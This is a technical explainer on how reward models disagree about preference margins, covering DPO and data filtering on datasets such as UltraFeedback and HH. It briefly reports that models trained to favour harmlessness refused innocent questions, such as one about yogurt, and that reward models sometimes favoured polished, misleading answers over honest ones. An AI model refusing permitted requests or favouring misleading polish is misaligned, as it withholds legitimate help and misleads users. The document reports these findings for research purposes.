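# Disagreement between reward models over preference margins, and filtering preference data by combining several reward sources

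## Preference pairs, reward margins and why datasets are filtered

Preference data filtering means selecting which response comparisons from a large dataset to train a language model on. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a response that an annotator preferred (the chosen response) and one that the annotator liked less (the rejected response). Developers train a chat model on these pairs late in its development, once it can follow instructions, so that it favours the kind of answer people want.

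Many filters rely on a reward model, a separate model that scores the quality of any response. A pair's margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. A large positive margin suggests that the pair is clear and correctly labeled, while a margin near zero suggests that neither response is clearly better. If the margin is negative, the label may be backwards. Filtering by margin is difficult because two good reward models often give the same pair quite different margins.

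### From comparisons to a reward model

A comparison records which answer won and nothing about the size of the win. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gets from wins to quantities. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big).$$

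Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, a lead of 3 to 95%, and a lead of 5 to more than 99%.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the rewards leaves every preference probability unchanged. Scores can therefore be compared only between responses to the same prompt. If a reward model gives a poem 7 and a tax answer 3, this is no evidence that the poem is better. This is why filters use margins, the differences in score between two responses to the same prompt.

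To see how developers build a reward model, take the one that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, made for summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a language model that could already summarise, put a new linear layer on top that outputs a single number, and trained the whole on human comparisons. With $y_w$ for the chosen and $y_l$ for the rejected response, the loss for one pair is

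$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.007 for a pair with a margin of 5 in the label's favour, 0.69 for a margin of zero, and just over 5 for a margin of −5, so the pairs that the reward model orders against the label have the most influence on training.

If this works, a margin gives the odds that the higher-scored response is the preferred one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked this by comparing score differences on held-out pairs with how often the higher-scored response was preferred. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, that frequency closely matched the sigmoid of the score difference. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. These results apply to pairs of the same sort as the training data.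 In a separate test on pairs that researchers had written by hand, the team found a few confident mistakes, and in each one the reward model strongly favoured a polished, misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. A filter usually applies somebody else's reward model to a dataset it was not trained on, so its margins may be less reliable than these calibration results suggest.

### DPO and the reward inside a policy

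In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model then supervises a second round of training. The model in training, known as the policy $\pi_\theta$, learns to produce responses with high reward, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ holds it near a frozen starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin from a known result about the best possible policy under that penalty:

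$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can afford to compute. It depends on the prompt alone, however, so it drops out as soon as one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the DPO loss for one pair:

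$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w-s_l)\big).$$

Here $s_w=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response above its value under the reference model, and $s_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. Multiplying either one by $\beta$ gives that response's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

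In DPO, the size of the update from each pair is proportional to the sigmoid $\sigma$ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen response's. A pair therefore gets little weight if the policy already ranks the responses as the label does, and a lot if it ranks them the other way. This works well when labels are correct, but when a label is reversed, the update pushes the policy harder towards the worse response the more strongly it favours the better one. DPO handles ties little better, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards widens and has no term for marking the two responses as equally good.

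### External and implicit margins

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, use both kinds of reward to select data. The external margin comes from a separately trained reward model $r_{\text{ex}}$:

$$m_{\text{ex}} = r_{\text{ex}}(x,y_w)-r_{\text{ex}}(x,y_l).$$

The implicit margin comes from a language model before and after preference training:

$$m_{\text{im}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

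Either margin is negative when its source disagrees with the label. The policy used to compute the implicit margin can be different from the model the developer wants to train. Deng and colleagues computed their implicit margins with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on only 2,000 randomly chosen pairs.

Deng and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of the implicit margin, so in their notation the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\, m_{\text{im}})$. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead include $\beta$ in the implicit reward, call the external margin "explicit", and take the absolute value of both margins. With $\beta=0.1$, the setting in most of Deng and colleagues' runs, an implicit margin of 20 under the first definition is 2 under the second. A margin of −20 also becomes 2, because taking the absolute value removes the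 minus sign that shows the source contradicts the label.

Multiplying every margin by the same positive number does not change their order, so a developer can ignore $\beta$ when ranking pairs by a single source but not when adding or comparing margins from several. Reward models also differ in how widely their scores spread, and a language model that grades responses from 1 to 5 cannot produce a margin above 4. A raw margin of 3 may therefore indicate an overwhelming preference from one source and an ordinary one from another.

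### Datasets and benchmarks

UltraFeedback is the dataset that comes up most often in this literature. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The version that Deng and colleagues train on has 61,135 pairs. They also use variants that replace the original responses with ones sampled from the model about to be trained. In these variants, a small reward model called PairRM picks the best and worst of five candidates.

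The TL;DR dataset holds human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Stiennon and colleagues first released 64,832 of them, and *Less is More*, by Deng and colleagues, uses a version with 92,858. HH ("helpful and harmless") is Anthropic's dialogue dataset, described by Bai and colleagues. Its base collection has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and *Less is More* uses a version of about the same size, with 86,372 pairs. HH is already mildly filtered. Crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred a response, and Anthropic left out the comparisons with the weakest mark. It treated the rest as equal, so preference strength plays no part in training.

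RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is the usual test for reward models. Each prompt comes with one verified better answer and one worse answer, and a model wins whenever it scores the better answer higher, whether by 0.01 or by 10. Two reward models can therefore have the same accuracy but very different margins, and a high rank is weak evidence that a model's margins are the right size. The benchmark has also become easy for good models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models score about 20 points lower on average on its harder version of the test.

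AlpacaEval 2.0 tests the trained chat model on 805 questions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate, which longer answers can easily inflate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking for concise answers lowered it to 22.9%. They therefore fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the model, the difficulty of the question and the difference in length, then set the length term to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% in the same test. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people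 vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction deals only with length, and judges have other biases, such as favouring lists. An older AlpacaEval uses the same questions but a much weaker reference model, so its win rates are not comparable with those from 2.0.

### Why filter at all

The simplest reason to filter is that labels are often wrong, or at least that another annotator would have chosen differently. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers carefully, but the labelers still agreed with researchers only 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports about 73% agreement among its training labelers. For HH, Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers, which they call poor. As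 a rough guide, if each pair has one right answer and two equally careful annotators err independently, 73% agreement means that each gets about one label in six wrong, and 63% means about one in four. Assuming one right answer is too strong, since some of this disagreement comes from differences in taste rather than mistakes.

Machine labels have the same problem. On 400 pairs where ties were allowed and chance agreement was 33%, Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched an individual human annotator 59.7% of the time, about as often as the humans matched one another. It matched their majority vote 68.6% of the time. Reward models can also prefer the wrong response by a large margin. Huang and colleagues give an example from a dataset labelled by a reward model, where the rejected response is the correct answer. The reward model's margin for that pair was 6.2 in favour of the wrong response,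 while the implicit margin of the language model they wanted to train was −5.5.

Many other pairs are close to ties. Deng and colleagues plotted the margins for TL;DR, HH and UltraFeedback and found a marked concentration around zero with both the external reward model and the implicit reward. The label on such a pair gives little information about what people want, but DPO still trains the model to widen the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards.

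Filtering also shortens training. Two passes over UltraFeedback with a model of 8 billion parameters took Deng and colleagues about nine hours on four A100 processors, and a tenth of the data should need roughly a tenth of that time. But scoring the data also takes time. In another of their experiments, on the same hardware, a reward model took about two hours to score 100,000 responses. At that rate, it would need close to two and a half hours to score both responses of every UltraFeedback pair, and each additional reward model would add its own scoring time. Filtering therefore saves meaningful time for a developer who trains many models on the selected subset, but much less for one who trains a single small model once.

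### One pair, three scores

Consider an invented pair. The prompt asks whether it is safe to refreeze thawed chicken. The chosen response is two correct sentences, and the rejected one is a long, well-organised article with a doubtful claim in the middle. A developer scores both with two reward models and with an implicit reward (without $\beta$):

| Source | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Sigmoid of margin |
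|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 99% |
| Reward model B | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Implicit reward | 1.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 95% |

Whether the developer should train on this pair depends on how the margins are combined and scaled. The average margin is about 2.5, which favors keeping the pair, but a rule that every source must support the label would exclude it. Read as odds, model B's margin of −0.4 is weak evidence, only 60 to 40 against the label. But if model B's margins rarely leave the range from −1 to 1, while model A's routinely reach 15, then −0.4 is substantial evidence against the label and model A's 5 is weak evidence for it. The implicit margin also depends on scale, since multiplying it by a $\beta$ of 0.1 reduces the 95% in the last column to 57%.

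Keeping a mislabelled pair is also usually more harmful than dropping a correctly labelled one. DPO will push the model towards the worse answer in a mislabelled pair, and the push is strongest when the model already favoured the better answer. Dropping a correctly labelled pair removes only one of 61,135 examples, which hardly matters. It would matter if reward models tended to disagree on a particular kind of prompt, such as those where a short answer is better, because a strict filter would then remove most of the examples of that kind.

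## How far reward models disagree on margins

Two reward sources can disagree about the direction, rank or scale of preference margins. They disagree about direction when one scores the chosen response higher and the other scores the rejected response higher. They disagree about rank when one gives pair A a larger margin than pair B and the other does the opposite, which can happen even if both sources support both labels. They disagree about scale when, for example, one source's margins run from −2 to 2 and the other's from −20 to 20. Rescaling removes a pure difference in scale. Rank has no effect on a filter that only drops pairs with negative margins, but it determines which pairs are kept by a filter that selects the top 10%.

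### Labels that a reward model contradicts

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five open datasets used for DPO. TuluDPO and ORPO cover many kinds of task, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs covers only programming. The team scored both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. In every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. In a dataset the size of UltraFeedback, the other 20–30% would be roughly 12,000 to 18,000 pairs. FsfairX contradicted fewer labels in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature makes the worse answer easy to spot.

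TuluDPO and UltraFeedback share many pairs, so the four rates are not independent. FsfairX was also trained on a mixture of preference datasets. If that mixture included any of the audited data, the contradiction rates are probably too low, since a model tends to agree with labels it was trained on. Djuhera and colleagues compared FsfairX with a second reward model and found similar results overall, but two models can each contradict 25% of the labels without contradicting the same ones.

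Margin sizes differed more between datasets than contradiction rates did. TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback had widely spread margins, with many large positive ones. HelpSteer's margins clustered around zero, which suggests that many of its pairs contain two answers of similar quality. Code-Preference-Pairs had some large margins and many small ones. The small ones often came from pairs where both programs do the same thing and the chosen one only adds comments.

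A contradiction rate does not show who is wrong. Suppose that one label in six is wrong, that the reward model picks the wrong response in one pair in ten, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The model then contradicts the label in

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times\tfrac{9}{10}+\tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{1}{10}\approx 23\%$$

of pairs, and in about 64% of those contradictions the label is at fault. Now swap the error rates, so that one label in ten is wrong and the model errs in one pair in six. The contradiction rate is still 23%, but the label is at fault in only 36% of the contradictions. A developer who drops every contradicted pair would mostly remove bad labels in the first case and mostly remove good ones in the second.

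Djuhera and colleagues then built a training set, UltraMix, from pairs that passed several filters, including one that required the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the first version, which had 170,000 pairs, averaged 54.16 over 14 benchmarks, only slightly above the 53.96 it averaged with TuluDPO. Adding 20,000 more pairs, mostly mathematics and code, raised the average to 56.04. They also found that filtering on reward alone was not enough to produce these gains. Because the filters for prompt quality and task type changed along with the reward filter, the results do not show whether the labels that the reward scores contradicted were wrong.

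### Why equally accurate models can disagree

Suppose two reward models each pick the right response in 90% of pairs and their errors are independent. They contradict each other whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in

$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=18\%$$

of pairs. If both made exactly the same errors, they would never contradict each other, and if their errors never overlapped, they would do so in 20% of pairs. A benchmark score of 90% is compatible with anything in between. At 75% accuracy, independent errors produce contradictions in 37.5% of pairs. Accuracy on a training set is likely to be lower than on a benchmark with verified answers, because a training set contains more pairs where neither response is clearly better.

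Shared errors are harder to detect than independent ones and may do more harm. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both score the wrong response higher in only 1% of pairs, so a filter that compares them will catch most mistakes. If the models were trained on similar data and share most of their errors, they rarely disagree, but nearly 10% of pairs could have a wrong label that matches both models' scores. Low disagreement can therefore mean either that both models are accurate or that they make the same errors.

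Two reward models can be equally accurate and still rank preference pairs by margin in opposite orders. For example, one model might give three correctly labeled pairs margins of 0.1, 2 and 5, while another gives them 5, 2 and 0.1. Both would score 100% on these pairs in a benchmark such as RewardBench, but a filter that keeps only the pair with the largest margin would keep a different pair for each model.

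### External against implicit margins

Deng and colleagues plotted one source's margin against another's for the same pairs. Their external margins came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which they chose because it scored highest on RewardBench among models of its size. Their implicit margins came from Llama 3.2 3B, which they had trained on 2,000 pairs.

On UltraFeedback, the correlation between implicit and external margins was, in the paper's words, "notably weak". Pairs with large positive implicit margins had widely varying external margins, some of them strongly negative, and pairs with large positive external margins had similarly scattered implicit ones. Scatter plots for four datasets in the paper's appendix showed the same lack of correlation. The text does not give a correlation coefficient or the share of pairs on which the two margins have opposite signs, so it is hard to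 compare this disagreement with the audit's 20–30%.

Two reward sources can have weakly correlated margins and still usually favour the same response. If both usually support the label, most of their margins are positive, which raises both averages but does not by itself produce a correlation. For example, if each supports the label in 80% of pairs and their margins are otherwise unrelated, their correlation is zero, but they favour the same response in 68% of pairs (64% where both support the label and 4% where both contradict it). The plots are therefore better evidence that the sources disagree about how pairs rank by margin than about which response is better.

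Implicit margins from different models matched each other much better. Deng and colleagues computed them with Llama 3.2 models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and found a strong correlation on UltraFeedback and on two datasets in the appendix. They take this as a reason to use a small model in place of the one they want to train. The result makes it less likely that the weak match with Skywork comes from random noise in the implicit margins, since unrelated noise in the two small models would have weakened their match too. But the two models belong to the same family and were trained on the same kind of data with the same loss, so they could easily share biases. Adding the second model's margins to the first's provides little new information.

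### Pairs that one model considers clear-cut

Some developers build preference pairs during training by having the model write several responses to each prompt, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. This pair has the largest margin available for that prompt, but the preference may still be ambiguous.

Deng and colleagues tested this by scoring such pairs with a second reward model of similar standing on RewardBench. Many pairs with a clear preference under the first model were ambiguous under the second. In the text, they do not name the second model or say how many pairs were ambiguous. They conclude that even this kind of data contains many pairs that contribute little to training and may harm it.

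Part of the effect comes from how the pair is selected. The highest-scoring of five responses is usually good, but the scoring model's errors have usually raised its score as well, and they have usually lowered the score of the worst one. A second model with different errors will therefore give a smaller gap. Suppose that scores are normally distributed and that the two models' scores for responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The best and worst of five responses are then about 2.3 standard deviations apart under the first model, but only about 1.2 apart on average under the second. The second model reverses the order in a little under one in five of these pairs, compared with one in three pairs picked at random.

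Choosing pairs by a large margin therefore makes the direction of the preference more reliable, but it also guarantees that the margin exaggerates the difference in quality. The exaggeration grows as the developer samples more responses. If the two models swapped roles, the first would give the smaller margins, so the second model's smaller margins do not show that the first model was unusually poor.

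### Scale and near-ties

Implicit margins have an awkward scale because it depends on $\beta$. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use a formula for the ideal policy that DPO would reach if it knew the true probability $\gamma$ that people prefer the chosen response. In terms of the implicit margin without $\beta$, the formula becomes

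$$m_{\text{im}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

If 90% of people prefer the chosen response, the ideal implicit margin is about 22 with $\beta=0.1$ but about 4.4 with $\beta=0.5$.

The same cut-off can therefore mean quite different things for different sources. For the comparison methods in their experiments, Deng and colleagues treat any margin between −1 and 1 as near zero, whether it is external or implicit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an external margin of 1 means that 73% of people would prefer the chosen response, while an implicit margin of 1 with $\beta=0.1$ means that only 52.5% would.

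Real training can also push the implicit margin far beyond the ideal. In a run with $\beta=0.01$, Deng and colleagues saw the log-probability of chosen responses fall from −400 to −1,400 while that of rejected responses fell from −600 to −4,600. The implicit margin therefore grew by about 3,000 from the start of training, or 30 after multiplying by $\beta$, which corresponds to near-total certainty. Models trained this way sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, so a larger implicit margin does not always mean that the model has learned the preference better.

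This matters most for near-ties. If people are evenly split, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the ideal margin is zero. But a typical dataset has only one label for each pair, so the loss is computed as if the chosen response always wins. With $\gamma=1$, the formula gives an infinite margin in favour of whichever response the annotator happened to pick. In practice, the margin is limited because training ends and because some similar pairs have opposite labels. The risk of an inflated margin is highest for pairs that the model trained on, because it can memorise their labels. Deng and colleagues reduce this risk by training their implicit source on 2,000 pairs, so about 97% of the UltraFeedback pairs it scores were not in its training data.

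Chen and colleagues tested how tied pairs affect training. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For Reddit summaries, they trained a model with DPO on the whole TL;DR dataset, then treated the pair with the smallest implicit margin for each prompt as a tie, which gave about 14,000 tied pairs. Adding ties to the clear pairs made DPO perform worse on nearly every comparison and kept the trained model closer to its starting point. This fits the idea that ties carry little information about quality. The summary experiment is weaker evidence because the model that identified the ties had already trained on them.

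Chen and colleagues also adapted DPO to allow ties, using P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper's 1967 model. With a threshold $\alpha$, the probability of a win for the chosen response becomes $\sigma(\beta m_{\text{im}}-\alpha)$, and some of the remaining probability goes to a tie. They set $\alpha=\log 3$, which makes two equally good responses tie half the time. A tie is then the most likely outcome until $\beta m_{\text{im}}$ exceeds about 0.85, which corresponds to an implicit margin of 8.5 when $\beta=0.1$. By this standard, many pairs outside the range from −1 to 1 are still close to ties. The adapted loss pushes the margin of a labelled tie towards zero.

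### Reward models with different objectives

The reward sources discussed so far are all meant to measure general quality. Some reward models measure something narrower, such as safety or humour, and they can disagree because they measure different things. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) measured how often such models order responses the same way. The study took responses from a Llama 2 7B model not yet trained on any of the objectives and scored them with two reward models at a time. Two models that scored at random would agree on 50% of response pairs.

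| Data | Objectives compared | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| TL;DR | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| TL;DR | General quality (DeBERTa) and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

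BeaverTails is a dataset of mostly harmful requests. Faithfulness means that the original post supports everything in the summary. The rank correlation is Spearman's, which compares the order of the scores, not their size. All six values are negative, so a high score for one objective tends to go with a low score for the other.

The comparison between the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models is the most informative. Both are versions of GPT-2 large, trained on different halves of the HH dataset, yet they rank responses in opposite orders about three times out of four. Since the models share a size and architecture, most of the difference must come from what annotators were asked to reward in each half. A thorough answer to a dangerous question scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, while a refusal does the reverse.

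Lee and colleagues do not say whether both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If some pairs mix prompts, part of the measured disagreement comes from differences between prompts, whereas a filter for preference pairs compares only responses to the same prompt. Disagreement on same-prompt pairs could be larger or smaller than the reported figures. The reward models are also small and old by current standards, and the humour and faithfulness scores come from classifiers that were not trained on preference pairs.

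Reward models that share an objective can also contradict each other on one set of prompts, even if they seem interchangeable on another. Lee and colleagues rescored responses with a second harmlessness model that had not been used in training. On HH, the models they had trained to weight harmlessness heavily refused some innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, but the second penalised them. The problem did not arise on BeaverTails, where the questions are dangerous and refusing is usually right.

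### What could cause the disagreement

Label noise is a plausible cause because human annotators often disagree, but it explains some of these measurements better than others. A wrong label can directly cause a contradiction between the label and a reward model, as in the audit. Two reward models, however, both score the responses without using the label, and changing it only reverses the sign of both margins. Label noise can therefore make them contradict each other only indirectly, through their training data.

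Another possibility is unfamiliar data, which Deng and colleagues suggest is why Skywork's margins worked poorly on HH. A model trained on the 2,000 pairs with the largest Skywork margins had a win rate of 82.25%, compared with 84.25% for 2,000 random pairs and 92.25% for the pairs with the largest implicit margins. With only 400 test prompts, the gap between Skywork and random selection could be chance, but the gap between Skywork and the implicit margins is too large for that. On TL;DR the order was reversed, with 66.25% for Skywork, 46.50% for random pairs and 30.75% for the implicit margins. Unfamiliar data would not explain the poor result for the implicit margins on TL;DR, because the implicit source had trained on pairs from that dataset.

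Length and style are harder to rule out. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word-sized pieces of text a language model produces. If preference training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, the implicit reward rises by 4 for a 400-token response and by 0.5 for a 50-token one. A trained reward model gives one score to the whole response, so it has no such built-in dependence on length, though it can learn from its training data to score long answers higher. This difference alone could weaken the correlation between external and implicit margins, but Deng and colleagues do not break their comparison down by length, so its contribution is unknown. Length probably also contributes to the disagreement between humour and helpfulness, since the humour classifier gives higher scores to short, casual replies and the helpfulness model to detailed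 ones.

The comparison between Skywork and the implicit margins cannot separate these causes, because the two sources differ in size, training data and method. A cleaner experiment would change one of these at a time. Researchers could test for length bias by repeating the comparison on pairs where both responses are equally long. They could test whether unfamiliar data is a cause by training the external reward model further on pairs from the target dataset and checking whether its margins move closer to the implicit ones. They would need several new human judgements for each contradicted pair to find out whether the labels or the reward models are wrong.

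The cause of a disagreement matters to a developer deciding which pairs to drop. If one source made a mistake, dropping the pair loses little useful data. If one source measures helpfulness and the other harmlessness, the pair may be a useful example of how to trade one against the other. If the 26% agreement rate holds for preference pairs, a filter that requires both models to support the label could keep at most 26% of the data, and it would remove nearly all the pairs in which the two objectives conflict.

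## The theoretical case for keeping pairs with large margins

Keeping only the pairs with the largest margins requires some reason to think that those pairs are better training data. Two papers offer mathematical arguments that they are. Deng and colleagues argue that noisy labels make a model learn preferences that are too weak, and that selecting pairs with large margins strengthens them again. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue that when margins are large and similar, the usual training loss comes closer to the one developers would use if they could ask many annotators about every pair. The central idea of each argument is sound, but neither establishes that larger margins are always better.

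### How noise shrinks a learned reward

Deng and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\langle\phi(x,y),\omega^*\rangle$. Here $\phi$ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and response, such as a language model's activations just before its last layer, and $\omega^*$ holds the correct weight for each feature. The true margin is $m=\langle\Delta\phi,\omega^*\rangle$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. They also assume that $m$ is positive, so the chosen response has the higher true reward.

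The labels follow a distorted margin, $m+\zeta$. The error $\zeta$ could come from a careless annotator or from a flaw in the reward model that produced the labels. A label then favours the better response with probability $\sigma(m+\zeta)$. The developer looks for the weights $\omega$ that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss over all pairs and errors. At the minimum the derivative is zero, and this first-order condition simplifies to

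$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\sigma(m+\zeta)-\sigma(\langle\Delta\phi,\omega\rangle)\big)\,\Delta\phi\big]=0.$$

The true weights $\omega^*$ satisfy it exactly when there is no noise, but generally not when there is, because the average of a function that bends downwards is lower than the function's value at the average input (Jensen's inequality). The sigmoid bends downwards for positive inputs, so an error in favour of the better response raises an already high probability by less than an equal error against that response lowers it. The true weights therefore predict stronger preferences than the noisy labels show, so smaller weights fit better. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage.

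Suppose that the true margin is 2 and that the error is +1.5 or −1.5, equally often. The labels then follow margins of 3.5 and 0.5, which give probabilities of 97% and 62% of a correct label. The average is about 80%, compared with 88% without noise. The model therefore learns a margin of about 1.37, which corresponds to 80%. If the errors were enormous, every label would be equally likely to be right or wrong, and the best weights would be zero.

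### When shrinkage holds, and whether it does harm

The Jensen step requires errors smaller than the margin, a condition that near-ties easily violate. The conclusion still holds if errors in both directions are equally likely. For example, a true margin of 1 with errors of ±3 gives an average probability of 55% instead of 73%, and a learned margin of 0.2. Lopsided errors, however, can inflate the learned margin. Suppose the error adds 1 nine times out of ten and subtracts 9 the tenth time, so that it still averages zero. A true margin of 0.5 then gives an average probability of 74% instead of 62%, and a learned margin of 1.02, about twice the true one. Annotators who usually exaggerate slightly and are occasionally fooled completely would make errors like these.

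The derivation also treats the error as unrelated to the pair, which is doubtful because people make more mistakes on comparisons that take effort. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the Bradley-Terry estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data if evaluators pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. Such errors can change the relative weights of features as well as the overall size of those weights.

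Uniform shrinkage is fairly harmless. If every weight falls by the same factor, a reward model still ranks all responses in the same order. In DPO, uniform shrinkage keeps the policy closer to its reference model, just as a larger $\beta$ would. With $\beta=0.1$, the noisy labels in the example lead to an implicit margin of 13.7 instead of 20. A developer could restore the margin to 20 by lowering $\beta$ to about 0.07, without dropping any pairs.

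Deng and colleagues conclude that shrinkage makes data selection "essential". This is too strong, because selection has an advantage over a smaller $\beta$ only where the shrinkage is uneven. In the linear model it is slightly uneven. With the same ±1.5 errors, a margin of 2 keeps 68% of its true size and a margin of 0.5 keeps 60%.

### How selection inflates the learned reward

Deng and colleagues propose selecting pairs whose noisy margin, $m+\zeta$, is large. An error is less likely to reverse the preference in such a pair, so fewer of the labels are wrong. Researchers often simulate annotators who likewise make fewer mistakes on pairs with larger margins. By default, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets a simulated annotator's chance of labelling a pair correctly to the sigmoid of the difference in reward.

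A large noisy margin also suggests that the error increased the margin. The labels on the selected pairs are therefore more one-sided than the true margins justify, which makes the learned weights larger. Deng and colleagues call this parameter inflation and present it as the way to counteract shrinkage.

The filter introduces a selection bias, and nothing ensures that it is the right size to cancel the original underestimate. In the example, every pair has a true margin of 2, but half appear to have a margin of 3.5 and half a margin of 0.5. A filter with a cut-off of 1 keeps only the first half, where labels favour the better response 97% of the time, so the model learns a margin of 3.5. The filter has turned an underestimate of 0.63 into an overestimate of 1.5. For the model to learn the true margin, the filter would have to keep all the pairs that appear to have a margin of 3.5 and about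 35% of the others. A developer who does not know the size of the noise cannot work out that proportion, so the two biases cancel only by luck or if the developer tunes the cut-off against an outside test.

This mechanism also requires the same errors to affect both the filter's margins and the labels. For UltraFeedback, the labels come from GPT-4, while Deng and colleagues' external margins come from Skywork. If Skywork happens to overrate a good response, that doesn't make GPT-4 more likely to prefer it.

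Filtering can still inflate the weights, because the sign of a margin depends on the label. Suppose one response is better in each of 100 similar pairs. GPT-4 labels it as preferred in 80 of them, and Skywork scores it much higher in all 100. The 20 pairs with the opposite label have large negative margins, so the filter drops them and the model trains on 80 pairs whose labels all agree. This is an improvement if the 20 labels were mistakes, but it makes the model overconfident if they reflected real differences in taste.

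*TUR-DPO* (2026) states that, with unlimited data, training that gives pairs different weights recovers the correct preference probabilities if a pair's weight does not depend on its label. A filter gives each pair a weight of 1 or 0. Filtering on signed margins breaks the condition because reversing a pair's label can change its weight from 1 to 0.

### Why filtered data needs early stopping or regularisation

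If the filter's reward is linear in the features, its weights order every kept pair the way the label does, so the kept data are separable. Scaling up those weights always lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite weights minimise it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and call regularisation or early stopping indispensable.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that gradient descent on logistic loss makes a linear model's weights grow without limit, but their relative sizes converge. A linear reward model's rankings therefore stabilise while its confidence keeps rising. Other optimisers, such as Adam, can converge to different relative weights.

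In DPO, size matters more, because the implicit margin measures how far the policy has moved from its reference model. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) worked out how the margin of a single pair changes during DPO training. With clean labels, it grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training time adds about 23 when $\beta=0.1$. If some labels are flipped, the margin instead settles at the value given by Chen and colleagues' formula for the ideal implicit margin, where $\gamma$ is the share of correct labels. With the same $\beta$, that value is 29 when 5% of labels are wrong and 46 when 1% are.

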